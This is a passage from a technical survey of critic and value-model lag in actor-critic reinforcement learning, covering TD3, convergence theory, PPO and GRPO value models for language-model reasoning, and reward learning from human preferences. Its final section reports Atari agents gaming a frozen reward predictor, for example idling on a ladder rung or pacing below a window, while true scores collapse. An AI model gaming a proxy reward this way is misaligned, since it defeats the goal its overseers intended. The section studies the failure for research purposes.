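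Even the improvement on Hopper may not come entirely from giving the critic time to catch up, because the delay also halves how often the target networks change. A more dependable benefit is that TD3 reaches a similar or better score with half as many policy updates.

*TD-Regularized Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) tested the delay on a linear control problem, where the true value is a quadratic function of the state and action. With a critic built from quadratic features, which match the problem, TD3 converged faster without the delay. With cubic features, which add terms the critic does not need and give it more ways to be wrong, removing the delay increased the number of diverging runs from two to six. The paper proposes penalising the policy's objective when the critic's predictions differ from their targets. With this penalty and no delay, TD3 converged in every run with cubic features.

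### Target networks as deliberate lag

TD3 uses $\tau = 0.005$, which gives the target network's parameters a mean age of 199 target updates, or about 400 critic updates. The next action in the target also comes from an averaged copy of the policy. The critic therefore trains towards the value of an older policy, as predicted by an older critic.

A target network can make the critic much slower to catch up with the policy. Suppose the policy improves so that the robot earns a little more reward at every step, and the critic fits each target exactly. Without a target network, the target is $r + 0.99\,Q$, so each update closes 1% of the gap to the new value, and the gap falls to 37% of its original size in about 100 updates. With a target network and $\tau = 0.005$, each target update closes 0.005% of the gap, so the same reduction takes about 20,000 target updates. That is 40,000 critic updates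 in TD3, which updates the target network once every two critic updates. Errors that affect only some states usually disappear faster.

TD3 can tolerate this lag if the policy changes little in that time. Fujimoto and colleagues found indirect evidence that it does when they tried Double DQN, an earlier method for reducing overestimation that uses the target network as a second value estimate alongside the current critic's. The method offered little improvement because the policy changed so slowly that the two networks were nearly the same.

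### When theory requires a slower policy

In a 1999 paper, Konda and Tsitsiklis analysed two time-scale training for critics that are linear in a set of features, extending Borkar's approach beyond tables with one entry per state. The fuller version by Konda and Tsitsiklis, *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, gives the condition on the step sizes. Let $\eta_k$ be the policy's step size at update $k$ and $\beta_k$ the critic's. Besides the limits on how fast each one shrinks, which the theorem of Heusel and colleagues shares, there must be some $d > 0$ for which

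$$\sum_k \left(\frac{\eta_k}{\beta_k}\right)^d < \infty.$$

For example, $\eta_k = k^{-0.9}$ and $\beta_k = k^{-0.6}$ satisfy the condition, because their ratio is $k^{-0.3}$ and the fourth power of that, $k^{-1.2}$, has a finite sum. Under this and other conditions, the distance between the critic and its best response tends to zero. If the critic learns from full returns instead of bootstrapped ones, the gradient of the policy's objective then comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again. With bootstrapping, a small error can remain.

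For this result, the critic only needs to include certain features, the derivatives of the policy's log-probabilities. The policy's gradient depends only on the part of the value function that lies in the span of those features, so the critic can ignore the rest.

TD3's delay does not meet the step-size condition for a two time-scale algorithm, although Fujimoto and colleagues describe it as creating one. The condition requires the policy's speed relative to the critic's to tend to zero, but updating the policy half as often as the critic keeps that ratio constant. In the terms of later theory, TD3 works on a single time scale.

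*Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (2022) reverses the time scales, so that the critic learns more slowly than the policy. This imitates value iteration, a classical method that always chooses the best action according to the current value estimate and then improves the estimate a little. A slower critic is therefore not always a fault.

### Convergence at a constant speed ratio

A bound in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) separates the sources of a critic's tracking error. PPO is a widely used actor-critic algorithm, and the bound assumes that the critic's loss is convex. Two of its terms are

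$$\frac{5\beta\sigma^2}{\mu} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{40L^2}{\mu^2}\left(\frac{\eta}{\beta}\right)^2 \overline{\|g\|^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the critic's updates, $\mu$ measures how sharply its loss curves, $L$ limits how fast the best response moves with the policy, and $\overline{\|g\|^2}$ is the average squared size of the policy's update direction. The noise term is on the left and the drift term on the right. If the other quantities stay constant, the critic step $\beta$ that best balances them is proportional to $\eta^{2/3}$, the same three-to-two relation that Wu and colleagues found.

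Two time-scale theory controls the drift by making $\eta/\beta$ tend to zero. But the drift also shrinks when the policy changes more slowly, as it does near a point where the policy gradient is zero. Chen and Zhao (2022) use this in *Finite-Time Analysis of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic* to prove convergence when $\eta/\beta$ is constant and below a threshold.

Their argument treats the critic's error and the policy's gradient as a feedback loop. In simplified form, let $Z$ be the critic's error and $G$ the size of the policy's gradient, with $Z \le z_0 + aG$ and $G \le g_0 + bZ$. Substituting one inequality into the other gives

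$$Z \le \frac{z_0 + a g_0}{1 - ab},$$

as long as $ab < 1$. A slower policy makes $a$ smaller. Once $ab$ is below 1, the errors no longer sustain each other, and both shrink as $z_0$ and $g_0$ do. *A Small Gain Analysis of Single Timescale Actor Critic* (2022) uses the same principle for an algorithm with one critic step per policy step.

Chen and Zhao's method needs about $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples, up to logarithms, to reduce the squared gradient to $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants, that is a tenth as many as Wu and colleagues' two-time-scale method needs. Chen and Zhao attribute the difference to two-time-scale training slowing the policy unnecessarily. Their proof assumes a linear critic, a finite set of actions, a policy that explores enough for the critic's equations to have a unique solution, and a robot whose distribution over states settles quickly under any fixed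 policy. It also assumes that the best-response critic changes smoothly with the policy.

Reaching a small gradient is easier than reaching a nearly optimal policy. In *On the Convergence of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic*, Kumar, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) calculate that the $\epsilon^{-2}$ rate corresponds to $\epsilon^{-4}$ samples for a policy whose total reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. They improve this to $\epsilon^{-3}$ for problems with finitely many states. In *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum*, Kumar, Dahan and colleagues (2026) reach $\epsilon^{-2}$, which no algorithm can improve on. They decay both step sizes at the same rate and reduce noise in the critic with a corrected form of momentum and a buffer of recent samples. The buffer's samples from past policies reduce the variation that arises because the policy keeps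 changing which states the robot visits. Larger batches from the current policy would reduce ordinary sampling noise but not this variation.

*Achieving $\epsilon^{-2}$ Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions* (2026) also treats the critic as tracking a moving target. In its bound, much of the disturbance from the policy shrinks as the policy's values approach optimal, so the critic's target becomes steadier. None of these proofs covers the large neural-network critics in TD3.

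### More updates from the same data

If lag were the main problem in robot control, training the critic more should help. One way to do this is to raise the update-to-data ratio, the number of gradient updates for each new step of experience. This can add policy updates as well as critic updates, so it differs from raising the update ratio. According to *R2R2* (2026), standard algorithms that learn from a replay buffer usually keep the update-to-data ratio at 1 to avoid overfitting, while recent methods use ratios of around 20.

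Raising the ratio alone can make training collapse. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes this to overfitting on early data, which leaves the networks unable to learn from later experience. It proposes periodically resetting some or all of the network parameters while keeping the replay buffer. Resets improved SPR, a method for Atari games, by over 40% at four updates per step. They more than doubled the performance of soft actor-critic (SAC), a relative of TD3, at 32 updates per step, which was also where SAC performed best.

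A reset resembles a refit test, except that it starts from new parameters and the policy keeps learning. The old critics had already received up to 32 updates per step, yet new networks did better with the same buffer. The problem was therefore the condition of the old networks rather than a lag that more updates would fix.

Resets also have drawbacks. *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025) points out that performance drops after each reset, that relearning wastes computation, and that nobody fully understands why resets work.

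In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) question whether early overfitting is the main cause. Early in training, they found inflated values even for states and actions in the training data. They linked these to overestimates for actions the robot had not tried, which the optimiser's momentum then amplified. Normalising the network's internal features to unit length allowed training at high update ratios without resets, including on difficult tasks with a simulated dog.

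*MAD-TD* (2024) also attributes the problem to wrong values for untried actions. As the policy changes, it chooses actions that are missing from the replay buffer. Extra critic updates on the buffer cannot fix this form of lag, because the critic needs new data about the current policy to learn what those actions are worth. *MAD-TD* adds data from a learned model of the environment, which can simulate the actions that the current policy would take.

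More recent methods mostly change the networks to withstand extra updates. *R2R2* cites two designs, BRO and SimBa, that use normalisation and other regularisation, and describes SimbaV2, a larger successor, as the state of the art. Extra critic updates can therefore help in robot control, but only with safeguards against overfitting and inflated values.

### Methods without target networks, buffers or a separate policy

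Several recent methods remove parts that TD3 relies on. *Deep Policy Gradient Methods Without Batch Updates, Target Networks, or Replay Buffers* (2024) studies robots with too little memory to store past experience. TD3, SAC and PPO all failed with a buffer of a single step. The paper's method, action value gradient (AVG), learns from each step once and then discards it. It stabilises updates by normalising its inputs and internal features and by scaling the critic's errors. AVG often matched the final performance of methods that use large batches, and it also learned on two real robots. Adding a target network made AVG worse unless the target followed the critic very quickly. With only one update per step of experience, the harm from the extra lag may outweigh the benefit of a steadier target.

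*Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids target networks in a different way when training on a fixed dataset. Its method, ALBUM, optimises two value functions together in a single objective, so it doesn't need a target network to stabilise regression towards the critic's own output. In the paper's experiments, two established methods performed worse without their target networks and paired critics.

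Özalp's method keeps bootstrapped targets but replaces the paired critics with one that predicts both a value and its uncertainty. It controls overestimation by subtracting a multiple of that uncertainty from the target, and it performs competitively with less computation.

In *Actor-Critic without Actor*, Ki, Ahn and colleagues (2025) remove the policy network and generate actions directly from the critic's gradient, so the robot's behaviour always reflects the latest value estimates. The critic still has to learn the value of that behaviour, but each critic update changes the behaviour immediately, and there are no separate policy updates to delay.

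## Language-model reasoning: value models that trail the policy

A language model learning to solve maths problems usually gets a single reward, at the end of an answer that can run to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses a value model to predict that reward at each earlier token. The value model is often as large as the policy, and its predictions have to keep up as the policy improves. Unlike TD3's critic, it can train directly on the final rewards, without using its own predictions as targets.

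### How a value becomes credit for a token

Let $s_t$ be the prompt plus the answer so far, just before the policy writes token $t$. The reward $R$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The true value of $s_t$ is then the probability that the current policy will reach a correct answer from there, and the value model's estimate is $V(s_t)$. In the simplest version of PPO, the token's advantage is

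$$\hat A_t = R - V(s_t).$$

PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. It takes several steps on each batch of answers, and for each token it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big),$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's present probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing once its probability has risen by 20%.

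*V0* (Zhang, Yao et al., 2026) gives an example of how much the true value can depend on the policy. Two models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, began a problem about complex numbers with the same correct derivation. The larger model then finished the problem with a geometric argument, while the smaller one switched to trigonometry and went wrong. The value of the derivation was therefore close to 1 for the larger model and close to 0 for the smaller one.

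Suppose a policy's success rate on some prompt has risen from 0.3 to 0.6, but the value model still predicts 0.3. The advantages at the start of the answer are:

| | Accurate value (0.6) | Lagging value (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| Wrong answer | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Average over the policy's answers | 0 | +0.3 |

Because the value estimate lags behind the policy, PPO rewards an average answer as if it were better than usual and penalises mistakes half as much as it should.

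The value is only a baseline here, so its error doesn't change the average direction of the update. The error does add noise, which matters because a real batch contains only a few answers per prompt. For a token that has no effect on the outcome, the noise in the update is proportional to the average squared advantage, which the lag raises from 0.24 to 0.33. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adds that the average direction is sure to be unaffected only for the first step on a batch. In later steps, the sign and size of the advantage affect which tokens PPO clips.

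Many systems use a more general formula, generalised advantage estimation, which adds up the later changes in value and shrinks each by a factor $\lambda$ for every token of distance. At $\lambda = 1$ it reduces to $R - V(s_t)$. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the advantage also depends on later predictions, and errors in those predictions can change even the average direction of the update.

An error that is the same throughout an answer makes the whole answer look better or worse than it was. An error that varies within the answer moves credit from one token to another. At $\lambda = 1$, neighbouring advantages differ by exactly the predicted change in value:

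$$\hat A_t - \hat A_{t+1} = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the policy wrongly claimed that $x = 0$ was an equation's only solution. The claim cut the chance of success by 0.992, as estimated from sampled continuations, but the value model predicted a rise of 0.036. PPO therefore gave the mistake slightly more credit than the text that followed it.

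### Measuring lag at the prompt

Zhang and colleagues trained three language models with GRPO, which needs no value model, and saved about 247 versions of each during training. They compared several ways of predicting which prompts each version would solve, checking the predictions against ten actual attempts per prompt. The predictors did not influence the policies, so the experiment measures how well predictors track a policy, but not how their errors would affect it.

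The standard value model was a copy of the language model with a numerical output. It trained first on the original policy's answers, then made five passes over new data at every step. The step-wise retrained model started from scratch at each step and learned only from the current policy's answers, so it could not lag behind the policy. V0 is the paper's own method.

AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a prompt the policy usually solves above one it usually fails; random guessing scores 0.5. Pairwise accuracy is how often the predictor gives the higher value to the more successful of two policy versions on the same prompt.

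| Policy | Predictor | AUC, first epoch | AUC, all epochs | Pairwise accuracy | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Standard | 0.708 | 0.840 | 0.675 | 0.113 |
| | Retrained | 0.769 | 0.757 | 0.876 | 0.187 |
| | V0 | 0.887 | 0.913 | 0.940 | 0.072 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Standard | 0.731 | 0.898 | 0.600 | 0.098 |
| | Retrained | 0.703 | 0.710 | 0.792 | 0.213 |
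| | V0 | 0.893 | 0.904 | 0.884 | 0.098 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Standard | 0.637 | 0.830 | 0.547 | 0.140 |
| | Retrained | 0.692 | 0.701 | 0.854 | 0.144 |
| | V0 | 0.883 | 0.879 | 0.956 | 0.099 |

In the first epoch, or first pass through the prompts, the standard value model has a much lower AUC than V0. Over all epochs, the gap narrows to 0.07 and 0.05 for two of the policies and almost closes for Qwen3-4B.

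Much of the first-epoch gap probably comes from poor generalisation rather than lag. AUC is not very sensitive to lag, because hard problems tend to stay hard. When Zhang and colleagues reused each prompt's success rate from the previous epoch, they still got an AUC between 0.73 and 0.86, even though those rates were a full epoch out of date. On prompts that the predictors had never trained on, the standard value model's AUC was only 0.51 to 0.56, against 0.69 to 0.71 for V0. Much of the standard model's improvement in later epochs must therefore come from training on the same prompts again.

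Pairwise accuracy is better evidence of lag, because a predictor can do well on it only if its predictions reflect changes in the policy. The standard model scored 0.55 to 0.68 on this measure, and the retrained one scored 0.79 to 0.88.

Retraining removed the lag, but the retrained model is still not better overall. Its AUC stays near 0.7 or a little above throughout training, and its squared error is higher than the standard model's for every policy. The likely reason is that it starts from scratch each time and has too little data to fit well. The current policy's answers are enough to show how strong that policy is, but the model loses what earlier answers revealed about which problems are hard. As Zhang and colleagues note, a predictor based only on the policy's overall strength would do well on pairwise accuracy but score 0.5 on AUC.

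### Making the policy's record an input

A standard value model stores what it has learned about the policy in its weights, so only more training can bring it up to date. V0 instead receives a record of the policy's recent results on 256 prompts, each marked as solved or not. A frozen language model converts the prompts into vectors, and a small trained adapter compresses them. TabPFN, a model pretrained to make predictions from tables of data, then compares a new prompt with the record and outputs the probability that the policy will solve it. When the policy improves, the record changes, so the prediction changes without any update to V0's weights.

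This gives the value model a fixed target, because the relation between a record, a prompt and the chance of success can stay the same throughout training. V0 learns that relation in advance from many versions of many policies. Part of its loss trains it to rank prompts correctly within a single record, because otherwise it could lower its error just by estimating how strong the policy is.

The record still has to be recent and fairly long. V0's AUC was 0.54, barely better than guessing, when the record held 32 prompts. It rose to 0.71 with 256 prompts and 0.73 with 512.

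Zhang and colleagues also tested whether up-to-date predictions help the policy. They used V0 to decide how many answers to sample for each prompt during GRPO training, so that fewer went to prompts the policy always solved or always failed. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, was 41.0% with a fixed number of answers, 44.6% when the number was based on success rates from the previous epoch, and 50.2% with V0. V0 also beat the previous-epoch success rates on three of four other benchmarks, by 0.5 to 2.8 points, and lost by 0.5 points on the fourth. Some of V0's advantage may have come from the first epoch, when there are no previous success rates to use.

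V0 predicts only at the prompt, before the policy has written anything, so its prediction can serve as a baseline for a whole answer but cannot be used to locate the step that went wrong.

### Value models that start out behind

A value model can be wrong about the policy before training starts. Practitioners often initialise it from a reward model, since both take text as input and output a number. But a reward model is trained to score finished answers and has not learned to predict what the policy will do with an unfinished one. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) found that PPO set up this way fails on problems that need long chains of reasoning. Early in training, the policy's answers became much shorter and less accurate.

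The paper's method, VC-PPO, pretrains the value model before PPO begins, which amounts to a refit at the start of training. It freezes the policy, generates answers with it, and trains the value model on their rewards. VC-PPO also sets $\lambda = 1$ in the value model's training target. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward would have a weight of only 0.6% in the target for a token 100 places from the end. The rest would come from the value model's own predictions, which are poor at this stage.

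VAPO, a 2025 recipe by several of the same researchers, also addresses biased values, along with widely varying answer lengths and sparse rewards. Wang and colleagues compared it with ordinary PPO on seven maths benchmarks. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, VAPO averaged 32.0% and PPO 34.6%; with an 8-billion-parameter policy, VAPO averaged 37.6% and PPO 37.5%. In describing their VAPO baseline, they list its clipping, length-dependent $\lambda$ and extra loss on correct answers but don't mention value pretraining, so the comparison provides little evidence about pretraining.

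Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li2SAO*, measured how far behind a value model starts without pretraining. They used explained variance,

$$1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(G - V)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)},$$

where $G$ is the value model's training target. A perfect model scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. After ten updates of the value model alone, when the policy began to train, the score was about −3 on maths problems and −5 on problems where the policy could run Python code. A score of −3 means that the errors varied four times as much as the targets. The value model reached 0 by step 30 on maths and around step 36 on the coding-tool problems.

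This cold start only partly explains the policy's early results. On the tool problems, a policy trained with this value model trailed GRPO from the beginning, by 6.0 points at step 100, but led by 1.4 points at step 500, as expected if the value model held it back at first and then recovered. On maths, the policy trailed by 9.9 points at step 100 and 11.1 at step 200, but its accuracy on the training problems fell behind only after about step 50, when the value model's explained variance was already positive. Bai and colleagues now begin training with GRPO's group averages and switch to the value model once it passes an accuracy test, which closed most or all of the early gap.

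Pretraining cannot keep a value model current, since even a perfectly fitted critic soon falls behind the policy again. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern consistent with this. VC-PPO learned faster than GRPO at first, but its lead shrank, and over three runs of each it finished at 50.9% against GRPO's 50.0%. The pattern would also appear if the value model were not good enough, which is the explanation Shan and colleagues favour.

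### GRPO and the price of an average

In place of a value model, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) uses a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

The average comes from the answers in the batch, so there is no learned critic to fall behind. In the earlier example, the group's average success rate would be close to 0.6 as soon as the policy reached that level.

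GRPO needs many samples to estimate the average accurately, because the variance falls only in proportion to $1/G$. With a true success rate of 0.6 and eight answers, the standard error is 0.17, more than half the size of the lag in the example, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 96 answers. If all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group gives the policy no learning signal. For a prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time, this happens in two thirds of groups of eight. GRPO also has to wait for the slowest answer in each group, which makes the data staler in asynchronous systems. It also gives every token in an answer the same credit.

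GRPO still takes less computation for a fixed number of answers. Shan and colleagues estimate that a value model as large as the policy adds 80% to the computation. VinePPO, another method without a value model, restores credit assignment within an answer by sampling several continuations from many points along it. Its estimates are always up to date, but each training step takes about four times as much computation as PPO's.

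Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *V0.5*, combine V0's prediction with a small group, starting from as few as four answers. Let $p$ be V0's predicted success rate and $m$ the observed rate among $k$ answers. Rewritten for rewards of 0 and 1, their baseline is

$$w\,m + (1-w)\,p, \qquad w = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{1}{4k(m-p)^2}\right).$$

A small disagreement could easily be chance, so the formula keeps the prediction. A large one suggests the prediction is wrong, so the formula moves towards the observed rate.

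Suppose $p$ is still 0.3 although the true rate is 0.6. If three of four answers are correct, the baseline becomes 0.61, which is almost right. If one or two are correct, which happens about half the time, it stays at 0.3. The method samples more answers when the disagreement is large, but here it would be too small to trigger that. Four answers are too few to detect a lag of this size reliably. *V0.5* still reports faster training than GRPO and gains of around 10% on some of its six maths benchmarks.

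### Errors within an answer

Li and colleagues tested whether PPO's value model tracks how the value rises and falls within a single solution. They estimated the true value at 19 intermediate points in each of 64 answers by sampling 128 to 256 continuations from the same policy. This Monte Carlo check takes far too much compute to use throughout training, but it provides a reference that does not depend on any learned critic.

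The sampled values often changed sharply from one point to the next, while the value model's predictions stayed nearly level, both early and late in training and for both right and wrong answers. Li and colleagues call this value flattening. It does not look like lag, because the predictions of a value model that was accurate for an earlier policy would still drop where a solution goes wrong, though perhaps by the wrong amount. The value model in these runs also had four times the policy's learning rate and a head start of 20 batches.

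Their explanation begins with the training target, which is the same final reward at every token. For an answer with reward $R$ and predictions $v_1, \dots, v_T$ with mean $\bar v$, the loss is

$$\frac1T\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac1T\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2.$$

The second term penalises any variation in the predictions within an answer. Suppose a correct answer had a true success probability of 0.4 during its first half and 0.9 during its second. Accurate predictions would have a loss of 0.185 on this answer, while a constant prediction of 0.65 would have a lower loss of 0.1225.

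The penalty cannot be the full explanation. Wang and colleagues show that the squared error, averaged over enough answers, is lowest when the predictions equal the true values. The penalty therefore distorts the value model only when data or training are limited. Li and colleagues propose a second cause that may matter as much. Neighbouring tokens share almost all of their preceding text, so their gradients are nearly identical, and training on all of them mostly repeats the same update.

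As a remedy, they train the value model at only three points in each answer, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, with a fourth near the end of very long answers. The value model's squared error against the sampled values fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at those three points. Compared with ordinary PPO, average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks rose from 37.6% to 45.6% for a 4-billion-parameter policy and from 48.5% to 50.5% for an 8-billion-parameter one. GRPO scored 39.3% and 47.9%. Three randomly placed points gave the smaller policy 36.6%, slightly worse than ordinary PPO, so the spacing of the points matters as well as the number.

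If lag were the main fault, training the value model on fewer tokens would be an odd way to fix it.

### Refitting with the policy frozen

Wang and colleagues directly tested whether a value model can predict if the value will rise or fall between points in an answer. At five stages of training, they sampled eight answers to each of 64 prompts, estimated the value at nine points in each answer from 128 continuations, and checked whether the model had predicted the sign of each change. PPO's value model was right 50.3% of the time at the first stage and 45.9% at the last. On its own, this decline could mean that the value model was falling further behind the policy.

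They then froze the policy and trained new value models on it, in effect a refit test that removes the lag. The standard value model was still close to guessing. It was right 50.5% of the time (95% confidence interval 49.2% to 51.8%), or 51.2% when counting only changes larger than their estimated sampling error. Lag may explain why accuracy fell a few points below chance during training, but most of the failure is misfit.

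TPPO, their alternative, builds each value from the previous one. By Bayes' rule, a token changes the log-odds of success by

$$\log\frac{P(\text{token} \mid s_t, R=1)}{P(\text{token} \mid s_t, R=0)}.$$

If the probability of success is 0.5 and the next token is four times as common in successful continuations as in failed ones, the probability rises to 0.8. TPPO's value model outputs one number per token, adds these numbers along the answer and converts the total to a probability. It still trains only on the final reward.

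With the policy frozen, this raised sign accuracy to 52.7%, a small but real improvement. The policy itself improved much more, with average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks rising from 34.6% to 41.6% for the 4-billion-parameter policy and from 37.5% to 45.9% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Either small improvements in token credit add up over a long training run, or TPPO helps in some other way too. Part of the gain came from TPPO's cross-entropy loss, because giving ordinary PPO the same loss also helped, though less.

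Shan and colleagues ran a more thorough refit test. They froze an 8-billion-parameter policy and trained standard value models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to convergence on its answers, using ten random seeds for each size. Their benchmark contained 14,190 partial solutions, each with 16 sampled continuations. Error hardly changed with model size but varied sharply between seeds. Neither more updates nor a larger network of the same kind would have fixed the error.

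They suspect that a single pass through a network is too little computation to estimate a value. Theorists have constructed decision problems in which computing a value is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a transformer that outputs its answer in one pass cannot compute these values at any practical size, but one that writes out intermediate steps can. These problems are worst cases, so they do not show that maths solutions are this hard to evaluate.

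The paper's own value model is a generative critic, which reasons in words about a partial solution before scoring it from 0 to 10. Its error was 20% lower than a standard value model's on problems like those in its training data, and about half the standard model's on AIME 2024. Larger versions did steadily better. A policy trained with the critic reached 51.9% on six benchmarks, compared with 50.4% to 51.2% in the three VC-PPO runs. The gain is modest and comes from a single run, which took about two and a half times as much total computation as PPO.

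The generative critic's prompt also includes the policy's size and its recent average success rate, a much shorter version of V0's record. Shan and colleagues intend this to keep the critic current as the policy improves. Adding this information lowered the critic's error from 0.058 to 0.051, but they measured this on a frozen policy, so the result doesn't show whether it helps the critic track a changing one.

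If small value models are as accurate as large ones, there is also a case for using the small ones, which need less compute. AsyPPO, a 2025 method, trains a policy with small value models called "mini-critics". Shan and colleagues class it with methods that make better use of a value model's predictions rather than making them more accurate.

Other recent work identifies faults that more frequent updates would not fix either. Gonzalez (2026), in *EasyPPO*, finds that prompts with very noisy rewards can dominate the value model's updates. Dividing each prompt's loss by the standard deviation of its rewards, combined with using smaller batches and handling overlong answers differently, raised PPO's best scores by a relative 15% in coding, 2% in maths and 9% in search. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) restricts the value model's predictions to the range of possible rewards and trains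 it on final rewards instead of its own estimates. With these and a few other changes, PPO-style training matched or beat group-based methods while sampling only one answer per prompt.

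## Atari agents trained on a frozen reward predictor

In 2017 and 2018, two overlapping teams at OpenAI and DeepMind stopped training a critic while the policy kept learning, to test whether the critic needed to keep learning too. The critic was a reward model (a "reward predictor" in the 2017 paper), and the policy was an agent playing Atari games or controlling a simulated robot. The agents' value networks kept learning throughout.

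### Learning a reward from short clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on seven Atari games and eight simulated robotics tasks without showing them the true reward. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent and chose the better clip in each pair. A reward predictor trained on those choices, and the agent adjusted its behaviour to earn more predicted reward. These three processes ran at the same time.

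Let $\hat R(\sigma)$ be the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps in a clip $\sigma$. The predictor learns by assuming that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma_1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma_1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma_2)}}$$

and making the observed choices as probable as possible. If one clip's total is higher by 1, the formula gives it a 73% chance of winning. Only the totals matter, so a comparison does not reveal which moment in a clip earned the reward.

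An Atari run lasted 50 million steps and used about 5,500 comparisons. The first 500 used clips from an untrained agent, and the rest were collected less often as the agent improved. The predictor trained only on the latest 3,000 labels so that new kinds of behaviour had enough influence on its training. In many runs, a program replaced the human and always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

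### Collecting every label at the start

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to find out what each contributed. In one version, they collected all the labels at the beginning of training. They used simulated labels for this test, with 700 per run on the robotics tasks, averaged over five runs, and about 5,500 per run on Atari, averaged over three. They described this version's performance as poor and published the scores as learning curves, without a table of final results.

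On Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It then played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. But with only 3,300 labels collected throughout training, agents matched or came close to the results of training on the true reward.

Christiano and colleagues attribute the failure to changes in the situations the agent encounters, which leave the predictor capturing only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player loses almost every rally, so early clips differ mainly in whether the agent lost a point. A predictor trained on these clips can learn that missing the ball is bad, but it sees few examples of winning a point. Once the agent can return every ball, such a predictor gives it little extra reward for doing anything else. The paper concludes that "human feedback needs to be intertwined with RL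 learning".

### A finished predictor and a new agent

The Pong predictor might have failed because its training data included no good play. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested predictors that had been trained alongside an agent until the agent played well. The experiments used six of the earlier games and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which an agent rarely finds any reward by chance. To help them find reward, most of the agents first learned to imitate an expert's demonstrations.

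Training then alternated between the agent and the predictor for 500 rounds. In each round, the agent played 100,000 steps with the predictor fixed, and the predictor then trained on old and new labels. Even this "online" predictor was therefore always slightly out of date while the agent played. The full schedule had 6,800 labels.

Ibarz and colleagues took the reward predictor from the best run on each game, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. This reverses the refit test, because the critic stays fixed while the policy changes. The new agents did not do significantly better than agents trained with a changing predictor in any of the nine games, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, even though having the benefit of every label from the first step should have made learning easier.

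The paper plots the predicted reward and the true score during one run of each of those three games. The predicted reward rises sharply while the true score collapses, a pattern that researchers later studied in language models as overoptimisation. The new agents could earn more predicted reward, but the predictor no longer matched the game.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes two of the exploits. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, it walked left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping to catch the suspect, though it sometimes jumped and missed.

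### Why a predictor can serve one agent and fail the next

Labels correct a reward predictor only in situations its own agent has encountered, so the predictor's output in other situations is a guess. The 6,800 comparisons in a full run cover at most 340,000 steps of play, less than 1% of the total, and nearly all of them show what that agent was doing at the time.

During online training, the agent exposes the predictor's worst guesses by acting on them. If the predictor overrates a useless behaviour, the agent repeats it, so the behaviour appears in the clips, loses comparisons and gets a lower predicted reward. This takes few labels, because a random clip from an agent that keeps repeating one behaviour will almost certainly show it. The schedule of Ibarz and colleagues implies about 50 new labels in the first round and about five in the last. Training therefore removes the exploits that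 the first agent found and kept repeating, but leaves others in the finished predictor. A new agent starts from different parameters, explores differently, and can find one of them.

Such an error might arise on the ladder if, in every clip from the first agent, the agent either spends one step on the top rung and gets the key, or does neither. A predictor that gives 1 point for the key then fits the labels as well as one that gives half a point for the key and half a point for each step on the top rung. But an agent that stands on the rung for a whole 25-step clip earns nothing from the first predictor and 12.5 points from the second. If the first agent had ever done this, a single comparison between that clip and another worth nothing would have exposed the error. Ibarz and colleagues also observe that their predictors matched the true reward less closely over short intervals than long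 ones, which makes games with imprecisely timed rewards exploitable.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) concludes from this that, in general, a reward model must be accurate on states the agent has never visited, so that the agent seeks out the good ones and avoids the bad ones. The paper reports no known principled way to achieve this.

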